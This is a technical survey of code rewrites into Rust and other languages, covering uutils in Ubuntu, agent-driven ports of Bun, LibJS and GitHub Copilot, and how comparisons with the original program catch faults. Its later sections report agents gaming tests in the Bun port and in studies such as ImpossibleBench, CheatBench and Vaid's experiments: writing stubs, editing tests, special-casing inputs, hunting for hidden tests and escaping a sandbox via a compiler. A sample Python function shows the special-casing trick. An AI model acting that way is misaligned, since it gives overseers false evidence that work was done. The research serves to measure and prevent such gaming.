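The researchers also counted warnings from Clippy, a standard tool that checks Rust code for poor style and likely mistakes, and from the model GPT-4o. The uutils code had significantly fewer warnings per thousand lines than C2Rust's. TranslationGym's code was easier to read than C2Rust's but much more repetitive. It did not differ significantly from the uutils code in overall warnings, though seven programs are too few to detect a modest difference.

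Clippy reported no risks of crashes or thread errors in any version, while GPT-4o reported many, including crash risks in the human-written code. GPT-4o's warnings could be wrong, but Tadesse and colleagues checked by hand and found that Clippy had missed some real dangers. Clippy looks for mistakes in ordinary Rust and often misses them in code that still resembles C.

For TRACTOR, human reviewers score readability on a five-point scale in six areas, such as error handling and documentation. On libgit2, ACTOR's translation received 4.2 out of 5, and the next best received 3.6.

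There is much less evidence about speed. Okhravi and colleagues describe how TRACTOR compares running time and memory use with those of the original C program, but they publish the results separately. Neither Schesch and Ernst nor Farrukh and colleagues report running times.

### uutils and Ubuntu

Scripts on Linux systems rely on the GNU core utilities for basic jobs such as copying and deleting files and reading the date. The uutils developers aim to match the GNU versions' behaviour and check this with the GNU project's own tests. Ubuntu made uutils the default in its 25.10 release in October 2025.

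A fault in the `date` command soon stopped automatic updates on some of these systems. `date -r` followed by a file name should print when that file last changed. OSTechNix explains that the uutils version accepted the option, but its developers had never implemented it, so the command printed the current time instead.

Ubuntu's update script used this option to find out how long ago it had last run. Rainer-Harbach (2025) reported in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug* that the answer was always zero, so the script never started an update. The bug also prevented the fix from reaching affected machines automatically, so Ubuntu had to ask users to install it by hand.

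Comparing the output of the two versions of `date` on one old file would have revealed the fault. But a harness that replaces all dates with fixed text would have missed it, and so would a test that creates a file and immediately reads its date, because the correct answer is then the current time.

Direct comparison had exposed an earlier fault in the same command. Klode (2025), in *tzdata fails to install when using rust-coreutils*, gave both versions the date "Tue May 13 09:57:28 UTC 2025". The GNU version accepted it, but the Rust version rejected it as invalid, and this rejection prevented Ubuntu's time-zone data from installing.

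Some users also noticed that the Rust commands took longer to start. In *uutils has more overhead*, a comment on the news site LWN, pixelbeat (2025) traced this to packaging rather than to Rust. Ubuntu's version puts all the commands in one large program, which loads every library that any of them needs. When pixelbeat built the GNU utilities the same way, they had the same kind of overhead.

### The security audit

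Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, hired the security company Zellic to audit uutils before Ubuntu's next major release. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, quotes a report of 73 findings, seven of them critical. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, counts 113 issues from the audit, 44 of which received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Canonical said the developers had since fixed the vast majority.

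Arthur's *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* reports that reviewers found most of the 44 CVEs by reading the code, and that neither the compiler's memory-safety checks nor Clippy had caught any of them.

Many of the serious problems were race conditions. For example, a program may check that a path leads to a harmless file and then delete whatever is at that path. Between the two steps, an attacker can replace the file with a link to something important. Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of such races.

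The uutils directory-handling module can keep a folder open instead of looking up its path again, which defeats this kind of attack. But GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Uucore package* (2026) reports that this protection was active only on Linux, leaving macOS and FreeBSD users exposed.

Whether a comparison with the GNU utilities could have revealed these faults depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault in uutils | Property | Could a comparison reveal it? |
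|---|---|---|
| `date -r` ignores the file | ordinary output | yes, with an old file and exact dates |
| `date` rejects a valid date | unusual input | yes, in one run |
| `chmod` can bypass the safeguard for the root folder | security | yes, if a test includes the right path |
| `mknod` mishandles security labels | security | only if the harness records the labels |
| Race conditions in file commands | security | not in ordinary runs, because nobody interferes |
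| Race protection missing on macOS | security | not on a Linux machine |
| Slow start | speed | yes, by timing both versions |

AMD and Debian list the `chmod` and `mknod` faults in their catalogues of known vulnerabilities. AMD's catalogue also includes a flaw in GNU `sort` that can make it read memory outside its buffer. Safe Rust prevents such reads, so the rewrite removed one source of vulnerabilities, but its developers still had to handle permissions and paths correctly and avoid race conditions.

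### Losses that recur whoever translates

The findings fall into the six classes of property as follows:

| Property | C2Rust | Language models | People (uutils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs | mostly preserved | many faults that tests missed | some options did nothing |
| Rare or invalid inputs | usually handled as in C | often rejected or handled differently | some valid inputs rejected |
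| Speed | little evidence | little evidence | slower start, due to packaging |
| Security | C's memory flaws can remain | few unsafe lines if the interface can change | fewer memory flaws, but races and bypassed safeguards |
| Structure | long and hard to read | shorter, sometimes repetitive | much shorter, with some style problems |
| Intent | bugs copied | some bugs copied, others repaired | little evidence |

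Both people and models wrote commands that accept an option and then ignore it. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file. Hassnain found that C2SaferRust's version prints the last three lines instead, because the program reads the option but never stores it where the rest of the code can use it. This is much like the fault in `date -r`. C2SaferRust started from C2Rust's translation of `tail`, which worked, so the mistake came from rewriting the code to make it safer and more readable, not from the change of language.

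Stricter handling of input is another recurring difference. A C program that expects a whole number will usually read " 12" as 12 and "3.14" as 3. Rust's usual function for this rejects both. About half of the defects Hassnain found in ACTOR's translations came from differences in how the programs read numbers, and the uutils version of `date` was similarly strict. Refusing bad input may be an improvement, but it breaks any script that relied on the old program to accept it.

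Some losses come from functions that look equivalent but are not. Farrukh and colleagues found that ORBIT had replaced C's `fputs`, which stops at the first zero byte, with a Rust function that writes everything. In another program, it chose a function that calculates powers less precisely than C's. Anyone who replaces a C function with its nearest Rust counterpart can make the same kind of mistake. C2Rust avoids this by continuing to call the C library, but its output contains more unsafe code as a result.

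The race conditions in uutils have a similar explanation. The order and form of a program's system calls protect it against races, and a line-by-line translation keeps both. A programmer who redesigns the command has to know already that the protection is needed, because neither the old program's output nor the Rust compiler shows this.

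## Reports on large rewrites done by AI agents

Most of the programs in the translation studies are short. Companies have had agents rewrite programs of several hundred thousand lines, but nearly all the evidence about those projects comes from the people who ran them. Their reports can show that a rewrite of this size is possible and, if the author is candid, what went wrong along the way. Anthropic's guide to migrations describes the worst outcome as deleting the branch and trying again. People seldom publish accounts of attempts that end this way, so the reports can't show how often these projects succeed.

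Many of the people who wrote these reports work for companies that sell coding agents. The reports' counts of known faults are minimums, because users may find more. Their estimates of how long people would have taken are guesses, because nobody did the same rewrite without agents for comparison.

### How agents ported Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account. Sumner created Bun, a JavaScript runtime that also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port to Rust.

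Memory bugs prompted Bun's port from Zig to Rust. A JavaScript engine frees unused memory automatically, while Zig programmers have to free it themselves. Bun combines the two, and mistakes in how they interact kept causing leaks and crashes. Many of these mistakes don't compile in safe Rust.

Sumner chose to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig at once, since a gradual port would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. The Rust was also meant to look like a mechanical translation, so that anyone who knew the Zig code could follow it. Bun's own test suite was used to check the port. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it works as a conformance suite for a version of Bun in any language.

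The work went through six stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial. According to Anthropic, one followed the guide, another wrote "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third used the differences to improve the guide. This exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread across the whole program.
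3. Agents translated all 1,448 Zig files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the result worked yet.
4. Agents repaired about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents got the basic commands to run, starting with the one that prints Bun's version number.
6. Agents repaired failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

For most tasks, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections, with up to 64 agents working at once. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found a memory error in code that had compiled. The code called libuv, a C library, to close a pipe. libuv does this slightly later, but Rust released the pipe's memory immediately, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The Rust compiler missed the error because it cannot check what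 a C library does with a pointer.

The agents also took shortcuts. When their task was to make each part of the program compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that do none of the functions' work. They wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the shortcuts stopped within a few hours. The compiler could not have detected the stubs, because they compile without errors, and the test suite would have exposed a stub only if some test relied on that function.

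In the first full run on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and by 14 May, 11 days after the start, the suite passed on every platform. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. Sumner checked that the tests were running and reports that none were skipped or deleted. The port added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work.

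At least one test failed because the port was better than the original. The test gave Bun a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep and checked for an error. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so it read the file without an error. An agent told only to make the tests pass could have restored the old limit.

### Four regressions and why the tests missed them

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions in the port, which are things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. The team had fixed them all. Sumner explains four and says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

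One bug in the rewrite from Zig to Rust came from an assertion, which checks that something is true and stops the program if it is not. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument in every build. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of release builds. Here the argument also registered a file for hot reloading, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. The release build never registered the file, and some React projects broke. A test on a debug build could not have shown the fault, and a test on a release build would have needed a React page served in a particular way and a reloaded file that had gone out of date.

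UTF-16 text uses two-byte units, so an intact file has an even number of bytes. Bun's Zig code ignored any leftover byte, but the Rust function that replaced it crashes the whole program. For example, if the bytes after the byte order mark are 41, 00 and 42, the Zig code returned the letter A, while the Rust code crashes. The test suite evidently contained no file with a leftover byte.

Differential testing would have found this fault quickly. One in 65,536 random files starts with a given two-byte mark, and half of those have an odd length. A harness that fed random files to both versions would therefore hit the fault about once in 131,000 comparisons, or about every two minutes at a thousand comparisons a second.

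**The shrunken limit.** Bun stores long filenames in a list, with overflow blocks for those that do not fit. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version. The agent wrote 64, with a comment that this was a stand-in until "Phase B". kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, describes phase B as a stage for verifying the code, but the stand-in outlasted it. The limit on filenames fell from about 8.4 million to 270,272. These figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

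8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered an off-by-one error at the end of the list of blocks, which the agent had copied from the Zig code. The Zig release builds on macOS and Linux did not check array bounds, so the old program would have written past the end of the list if anyone had reached it. Rust does check them, so the new program stopped with an error. The test suite would have needed a project with more than 270,000 filenames to catch this. Searching the code for comments about unfinished code would have taken much less work.

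In Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust, the interactive update command displayed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` when links were turned on. Bun marks colours in its messages with codes such as `<r>`, which it replaces with control characters for the terminal. The Zig code replaced these codes before inserting values into the message, but the Rust function inserted the values first and then searched the finished text. When Bun printed a package name as a clickable link, the link ended in a backslash, which changed how the function read the `<r>` after it. To catch this, a test would have had to run the command with links turned on and check the exact characters on the screen.

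Reading the two versions side by side is a poor way to catch faults of this kind, because the lines look the same. To notice the fault, a person or a reviewing agent has to know that the two languages treat those lines differently.

### What improved in Bun

Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in 1.3.14, the last version in Zig. They range from crashes and memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. Sumner also reports these measurements:

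| Measure | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after 2,000 builds in one process | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |
| Program size, Linux | 88 MB | 70 MB |
| Program size, Windows | 94 MB | 76 MB |
| Web requests per second, Bun's own server | 169,600 | 177,700 |
| Time to build a project with Next.js | 13.62 s | 13.03 s |
| Median startup of Claude Code on Linux | 517 ms | 464 ms |

The memory improvement is the easiest to attribute to Rust. The Zig version leaked about 3 MB in every build. Rust runs clean-up code automatically when a value goes out of scope, while a Zig programmer must call it explicitly wherever it is needed. The team had tried to fix these leaks in Zig but did not trust the result enough to merge it.

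The program shrank by 18 MB on both Linux and Windows. The initial rewrite accounted for 6.8 MB of that on Linux and 3.8 MB on Windows. The team got the rest through other work, such as compressing language data and merging identical functions.

About 4% of Bun's Rust code, or 27,000 lines of 780,000, is unsafe. Of the unsafe blocks, 78% are a single line, usually a pointer from C++ or a call to a C library. Some of these blocks will remain because Bun depends on a JavaScript engine written in C++.

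### Kelley's criticism

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied a day later in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). Kelley has an interest in the matter too, since Bun had been one of Zig's best-known users and the two projects had fallen out. Kelley nevertheless admits having doubted that the technology could manage such a port.

Kelley's main objection is that Bun's test suite could miss new bugs. The developers relied on it to catch mistakes in a million lines of new code, but it had failed to catch the bugs that prompted them to rewrite the Zig code.

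The 19 regressions support this. But the test suite had less to check in the port than in ordinary development. Years of use had already tested the original code's everyday behaviour, so the suite only had to catch departures from it. Sumner also relied on the reviewing agents and personally read much of the code. Kelley's description of the code as unreviewed is fair only if reviews by agents don't count.

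Bun's developers used the old program as the specification but judged the new one by a fixed set of tests. Sumner's account includes no systematic comparison of the two programs' outputs, which would have been a more direct way to find differences in behavior. After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers, which read code and configuration files. The fuzzer ran them 100 billion times and led to around 15 repairs. Fuzzing the new program alone finds crashes, but running the same files through the last Zig version would also have exposed wrong outputs. Claude also carried out 11 rounds of security review.

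Kelley makes several smaller points. Sumner credits the gain in speed to an optimisation that works across C++ and Rust, and Kelley replies that Zig had supported it all along. Kelley says the work on program size had nothing to do with the change of language. Sumner partly concedes this, blaming the team's overuse of one Zig feature for much of the initial difference. Sumner also says Bun's developers had fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the developers had told the Zig team they weren't fuzzing anything.

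Kelley also asked how long the new version takes to compile. The Zig compiler, which has about as much code as Bun had before the rewrite, builds from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuilds in 90 milliseconds after an edit. Sumner gives no comparable figures, but Anthropic's guide says that Rust's build tool took minutes on this project. The Bun team has to wait for these builds during ordinary development, and comparing the outputs of the old and new versions would not reveal that delay.

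Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that an installed copy contained Bun 1.4.0, which was then available to other users only as a preview. According to Sumner, hardly any of Claude Code's users noticed a change.

### LibJS: identical output at every step

A smaller port from February used a much stricter comparison. LibJS is the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes translating the front part of the engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads JavaScript source, builds a syntax tree of its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out.

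Kling, Ladybird's founder, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to port code to Rust. He decided which parts to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Different models then reviewed the code for mistakes. The port took about two weeks and produced some 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling estimates it would have taken several months by hand.

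From the start, Kling required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The Rust code copies the way the C++ code assigns temporary storage, because a different assignment would change the bytecode even though it would make no difference to users. If the two versions produce the same bytecode, the rest of the engine will run the script in the same way, so any fault in the port that affects a script's results will show up in the comparison. The outputs can be compared without normalising them or writing down the expected results.

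Kling compared the two versions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. There were no regressions, and Ladybird's speed benchmarks did not get worse. Kling also tested the versions on inputs from real use by browsing the web with both running in lockstep on every piece of JavaScript.

This approach would have exposed some of Bun's regressions sooner, but only on inputs that somebody tried. Ordinary web pages rarely contain the malformed scripts that an attacker would send. Requiring identical bytecode also preserves the old compiler's mistakes. Kling accepts this for the first version, putting compatibility with the C++ code ahead of correctness. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the project retires the C++ version.

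Kling's figure of zero and Sumner's figure of 19 are not directly comparable. Kling published the result when announcing the port, while Sumner wrote eight weeks after the merge. LibJS's front end is also a much easier subject, because it turns text into instructions without waiting for networks, files or clocks. Parts of Bun, such as its parsers and bundler, do similar work and would suit the same kind of comparison.

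### Krieger's port: seven scenarios

Anthropic reports that the port of Krieger's Python tool came to 165,000 lines of TypeScript and took a weekend. The tool had no portable test suite and no single output as convenient as bytecode. The new version was a redesign, so comparing individual files with the originals would not have helped. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, revising the rules after each run and discarding the code from the first two.

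Claude wrote a short script that ran seven real-world scenarios on both the Python original and the rewrite and listed the differences. A separate agent fixed the code for each failing scenario, and the process repeated until all seven passed. A final check compared the output of every command with that of the original.

Seven scenarios are too few to show that the two versions behave the same. Even if the scenarios had been fresh and randomly chosen, seven matches would show with 95% confidence only that the versions differ on less than about 35% of uses. These matches are weaker evidence than that, because the agents had repaired the program until all seven matched. Checking every command covered more of the program, but a command can work with one set of options and fail with another.

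Claude then designed its own end-to-end tests and ran them overnight for four nights in a row, fixing what failed. Anthropic says this caught small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have included. But Claude both wrote the program and chose the test inputs, so it may have left out inputs on which the program fails.

Anthropic's guide recommends checking that the judge passes the original program and fails code that somebody has deliberately broken. The second check is a simple form of mutation testing. Anthropic doesn't say how Krieger's scenarios did on broken code.

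### Replacing a program while people use it

Bun's developers replaced everything in one merge, whereas GitHub moved its Copilot agent's runtime from TypeScript to Rust in stages. The runtime manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models, and the Rust version has more than 800,000 lines. Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work and explains in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't practical before agents.

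The developers moved one component at a time and kept publishing new versions. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) counts 135 releases in about three and a half months. During that time the old and new languages had to work together, through an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code. This is the temporary code that Sumner wanted to avoid. But each release introduced a limited amount of new code, so faults were easier to trace to their causes.

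The steps were still large. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review), which works out to an average of over 6,000 lines each.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the code to other languages. The agents cost about $120,000, and Engineer's Codex also counts roughly three weeks of Toub's time. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version ran three to six times faster as a separate process and six to 21 times faster inside another program, an option users had to turn on.

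Engineer's Codex says that rewrites suit agents because the old program acts as the specification, but warns that agents miss the program's hidden behaviour. Anthropic faced this problem when it moved its Messages API, the service through which customers and its own apps reach Claude, from Python to Rust. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) says that Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. Checking it was harder than writing it, because users of a live service often depend on quirks that no test covers.

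Anthropic checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences. Real requests are a better source of inputs than a test suite because they show which quirks customers use, but they also make the comparison harder to set up. A language model's replies vary from one call to the next, so a test harness for a service that calls one has to hold the model's output fixed or leave it out of the comparison. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar change at Microsoft, which moved the product's runtime from Python to Rust while it was live.

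### Using GCC to check a new C compiler

Agent teams also wrote the C compiler in which Regehr's tools found 34 translation bugs. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published it in February 2026. The agents used GCC as a reference but were not porting it.

The goal was for the new compiler to compile the Linux kernel. When a kernel fails to start, the failure doesn't show which of its thousands of files the compiler got wrong. Carlini's harness therefore compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and further runs could narrow it down. This let agents work on different faults at the same time.

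This comparison uses only valid programs, since the kernel's source is valid C. A compiler must also reject invalid programs, and users reported that the new compiler was weak at this. GCC could have served as a reference for this too. A harness could delete a declaration or change a type in a valid program and check whether both compilers reject the result.

### What people read and what they left to the comparison

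None of these projects relied on a person reading all the new code. At 500 lines an hour, reading the million lines added to Bun would take about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. The 800,000 lines of Copilot code would take 1,600 hours, but Toub spent about three weeks on the project, and Jovanović says no human read all of the code. Reading the LibJS code would take about 50 hours, which is feasible within a two-week port.

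| Project | What people examined | What decided whether the versions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | the porting guide, the agents' reviews and much of the code beside the Zig | a conformance suite |
| LibJS | each step, through hundreds of prompts | identical syntax trees and bytecode |
| Krieger's tool | the results of complete runs, to revise the rules | seven scenarios, every command's output and tests by Claude |
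| Copilot | pull requests, one component at a time | automated tests |

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand. Sumner found the stubs this way. Anthropic similarly advises developers to look for patterns and leave individual failures to the agents. This works well for recurring mistakes, but it can miss a mistake that occurs only once, like the number 64 in Bun's filename list, because it forms no pattern.

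Reading the ported code is also less useful to someone who doesn't know the new language well. Sumner's team could follow the Rust because it mirrored Zig code they knew. Danjou's *i shipped rust i cant write rust* describes the other extreme, where the person publishing the port has to rely almost entirely on tests and comparisons.

### Whether a rewrite inherits its reference's licence

The owner of a program can usually rewrite it without asking anyone, but someone who rewrites another person's open-source program may have to keep its licence. US copyright law counts a translation as a derivative work, and a line-by-line port is very likely a translation. The law is less clear when an agent writes new code with the same behaviour.

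In March 2026, a dispute arose over chardet, a Python library that guesses how a text file is encoded. It was licensed under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. The maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used Claude to write a new version with the same name and interface and released it under the more permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence after working with the old code for years. Blanchard replied that the new code was written from scratch and shared very little text with the old.

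The traditional way to avoid such disputes is a clean-room rewrite, in which the programmers never see the original source. Hiding the source from an agent imitates this, but if the model's training data included the library's public source code, the rewrite may not count as clean-room.

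## Experiments on agents that pass tests without doing the task

The stubs that agents wrote while porting Bun are an example of test gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without doing the work the check is meant to test. Agents can also game a check that compares their code with a reference program.

Suppose an agent has to rewrite the C averaging function in Python and match the original on a fixed list of inputs. One of them is the pair of two billions, for which the C function returns −147,483,648 on a typical machine. An honest rewrite would imitate 32-bit arithmetic, but the agent could write this instead:

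```python
def average(a, b):
    if a == 2_000_000_000 and b == 2_000_000_000:
        return -147_483_648
    return (a + b) // 2
```

The function passes that test. For 2,000,000,000 and 1,900,000,000, however, it returns 1,950,000,000, while the C function returns −197,483,648. Special-casing a known input like this is one of several ways to game a comparison:

| What the agent does | Why the comparison still passes | What exposes it |
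|---|---|---|
| Special-cases the known inputs | each tested input has a stored answer | inputs the agent has never seen |
| Deletes, skips or loosens tests | the failing check no longer runs | an untouched copy of the tests |
| Calls the old program | the reference produces both outputs | a machine without the old program |
| Leaves a stub | no test reaches the function | a test for every function in the original |

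### ImpossibleBench

On an ordinary task, a program that passes the tests may also do the task correctly, so it is hard to count how often agents cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks where no program can both follow the description and pass the tests. A language model altered the tests for 103 programming-contest problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict their descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, one function should count 2 integers between 10 and 20, but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test is kept along with the wrong one, and an ordinary function cannot pass both.

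The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

Agents edited the tests, special-cased the inputs, counted calls so that a function could return a different answer the second time, or redefined equality. In one project, GPT-5 wrote an error code that compared equal to any string, so a test that expected two different codes passed. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

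Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero but made agents do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent special-casing. Hiding tests should hurt performance less in a rewrite, because the agent can still run the reference program to see how it behaves.

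The instructions also affected how often models passed tests without doing the task. GPT-5 did this on 92% of the conflicting contest problems under the loosest prompt, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. OpenAI's o3 still did it on 33% under the stricter prompt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, but letting it flag a task for a person and quit lowered the rate to 9%. This option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. In a rewrite, the equivalent is a list where the agent can record any difference it could not remove and explain why, so that a person can decide what to do about it.

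Held-out tests can also reveal gaming. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. In one set of comparisons, an AI judge found gaming in 51% of GPT-5.4's runs and 71% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Scores fell further from public to held-out data in the runs it flagged than in the others. The judge had seen the held-out scores, so this is weak evidence that it was accurate. Still, a rewrite that does much worse on held-out inputs than on visible ones deserves a closer look.

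### Results for newer models

ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20% when prompted not to. Opus 4.6 gamed 45% without that prompt and 37.5% with it. For Opus 4.7, All Things How gives 45% without the prompt and 12.5% with it.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise tasks of this kind in *CheatBench* because an agent that meets an obviously broken test may conclude that the assignment is faulty and repair it openly, which is different from cheating. The objection is stronger for rewrites, where the owner may want the agent to match a recorded output that contradicts the manual. But impossible tests do occur in rewrites. For example, if a harness doesn't normalise the time of printing, no program can match the recorded output without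 cheating.

CheatBench gives agents hard tasks that look possible, and leaves a shortcut available. In its software category, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose version history already contains the fix, and looking for the fix there counts as cheating. The other nine categories include proving theorems, designing proteins and playing chess.

| Agent | Cheating on software tasks | Overall score |
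|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix but cheated in most of the other categories, so avoiding one kind of shortcut is weak evidence that an agent will avoid another. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. The software that runs the agent also affects how often it cheats. When they moved Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own agent software to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%.

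The software category is an imperfect guide to rewrites, because reading the original code is often part of the job. Searching for the held-out tests would be a closer equivalent. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tried such searches, even in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. The models searched the project's history, then the version-control system's data files, and finally the whole disk for hidden tests or a newer copy of the source. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. ImpossibleBench, however, found more gaming on easier tasks, perhaps because an agent has to understand a program fairly well before it can pass the tests by cheating.

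ProgramBench, by Yang and colleagues, and Epoch AI's MirrorCode score the agent's code in a separate environment, so the agent cannot find the held-out tests in its own. The build tools also have to be kept separate from the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an external test in which the model worked in a sealed environment but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. A harness that compiles the agent's code where the held-out tests are stored has the same weakness.

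Agents game tests much less often when the set-up encourages it less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts unearned passes on existing benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, no model had more than two such passes in 67 or more tasks. On another benchmark, ALE, Claude Fable 5 had eight in 21, although with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. In a large group of coding tasks used to train its 5.1 models, Anthropic found that attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. Cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

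### Shortcuts that spread between agents

When many agents work on the same rewrite, they can copy each other's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using contest problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test was wrong. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete a task.

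Agents in a team could open a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. In most experiments, the harness marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. The following results come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
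| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Agents seem to take acceptance as permission to cheat. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty file cheated. But permission cannot fully explain the cheating, because many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat also showed agents a way to pass.

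Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting agents raise warnings before then. Rejecting a stub may not be enough if the code stays where other agents can read it, though Vaid did not test whether removing it helps. Starting a fresh agent for each task may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

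The effect depends on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found the older Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the results do not consistently favour one company's models. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Most of the experiments started from a cheat that Vaid had planted.

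### Tests that check very little

An agent can also weaken a comparison without any shortcut, by writing tests that run the code but barely check the result. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 sets of test-file changes that five coding agents had submitted to 2,807 open-source projects. They searched the added lines for assertions and sorted the changes into eight categories. Changes in the weak categories contain no assertion, or check only that a result exists, that a condition is true, or that one function called another. Those in the strong categories compare a value with an expected one or check for a particular error.

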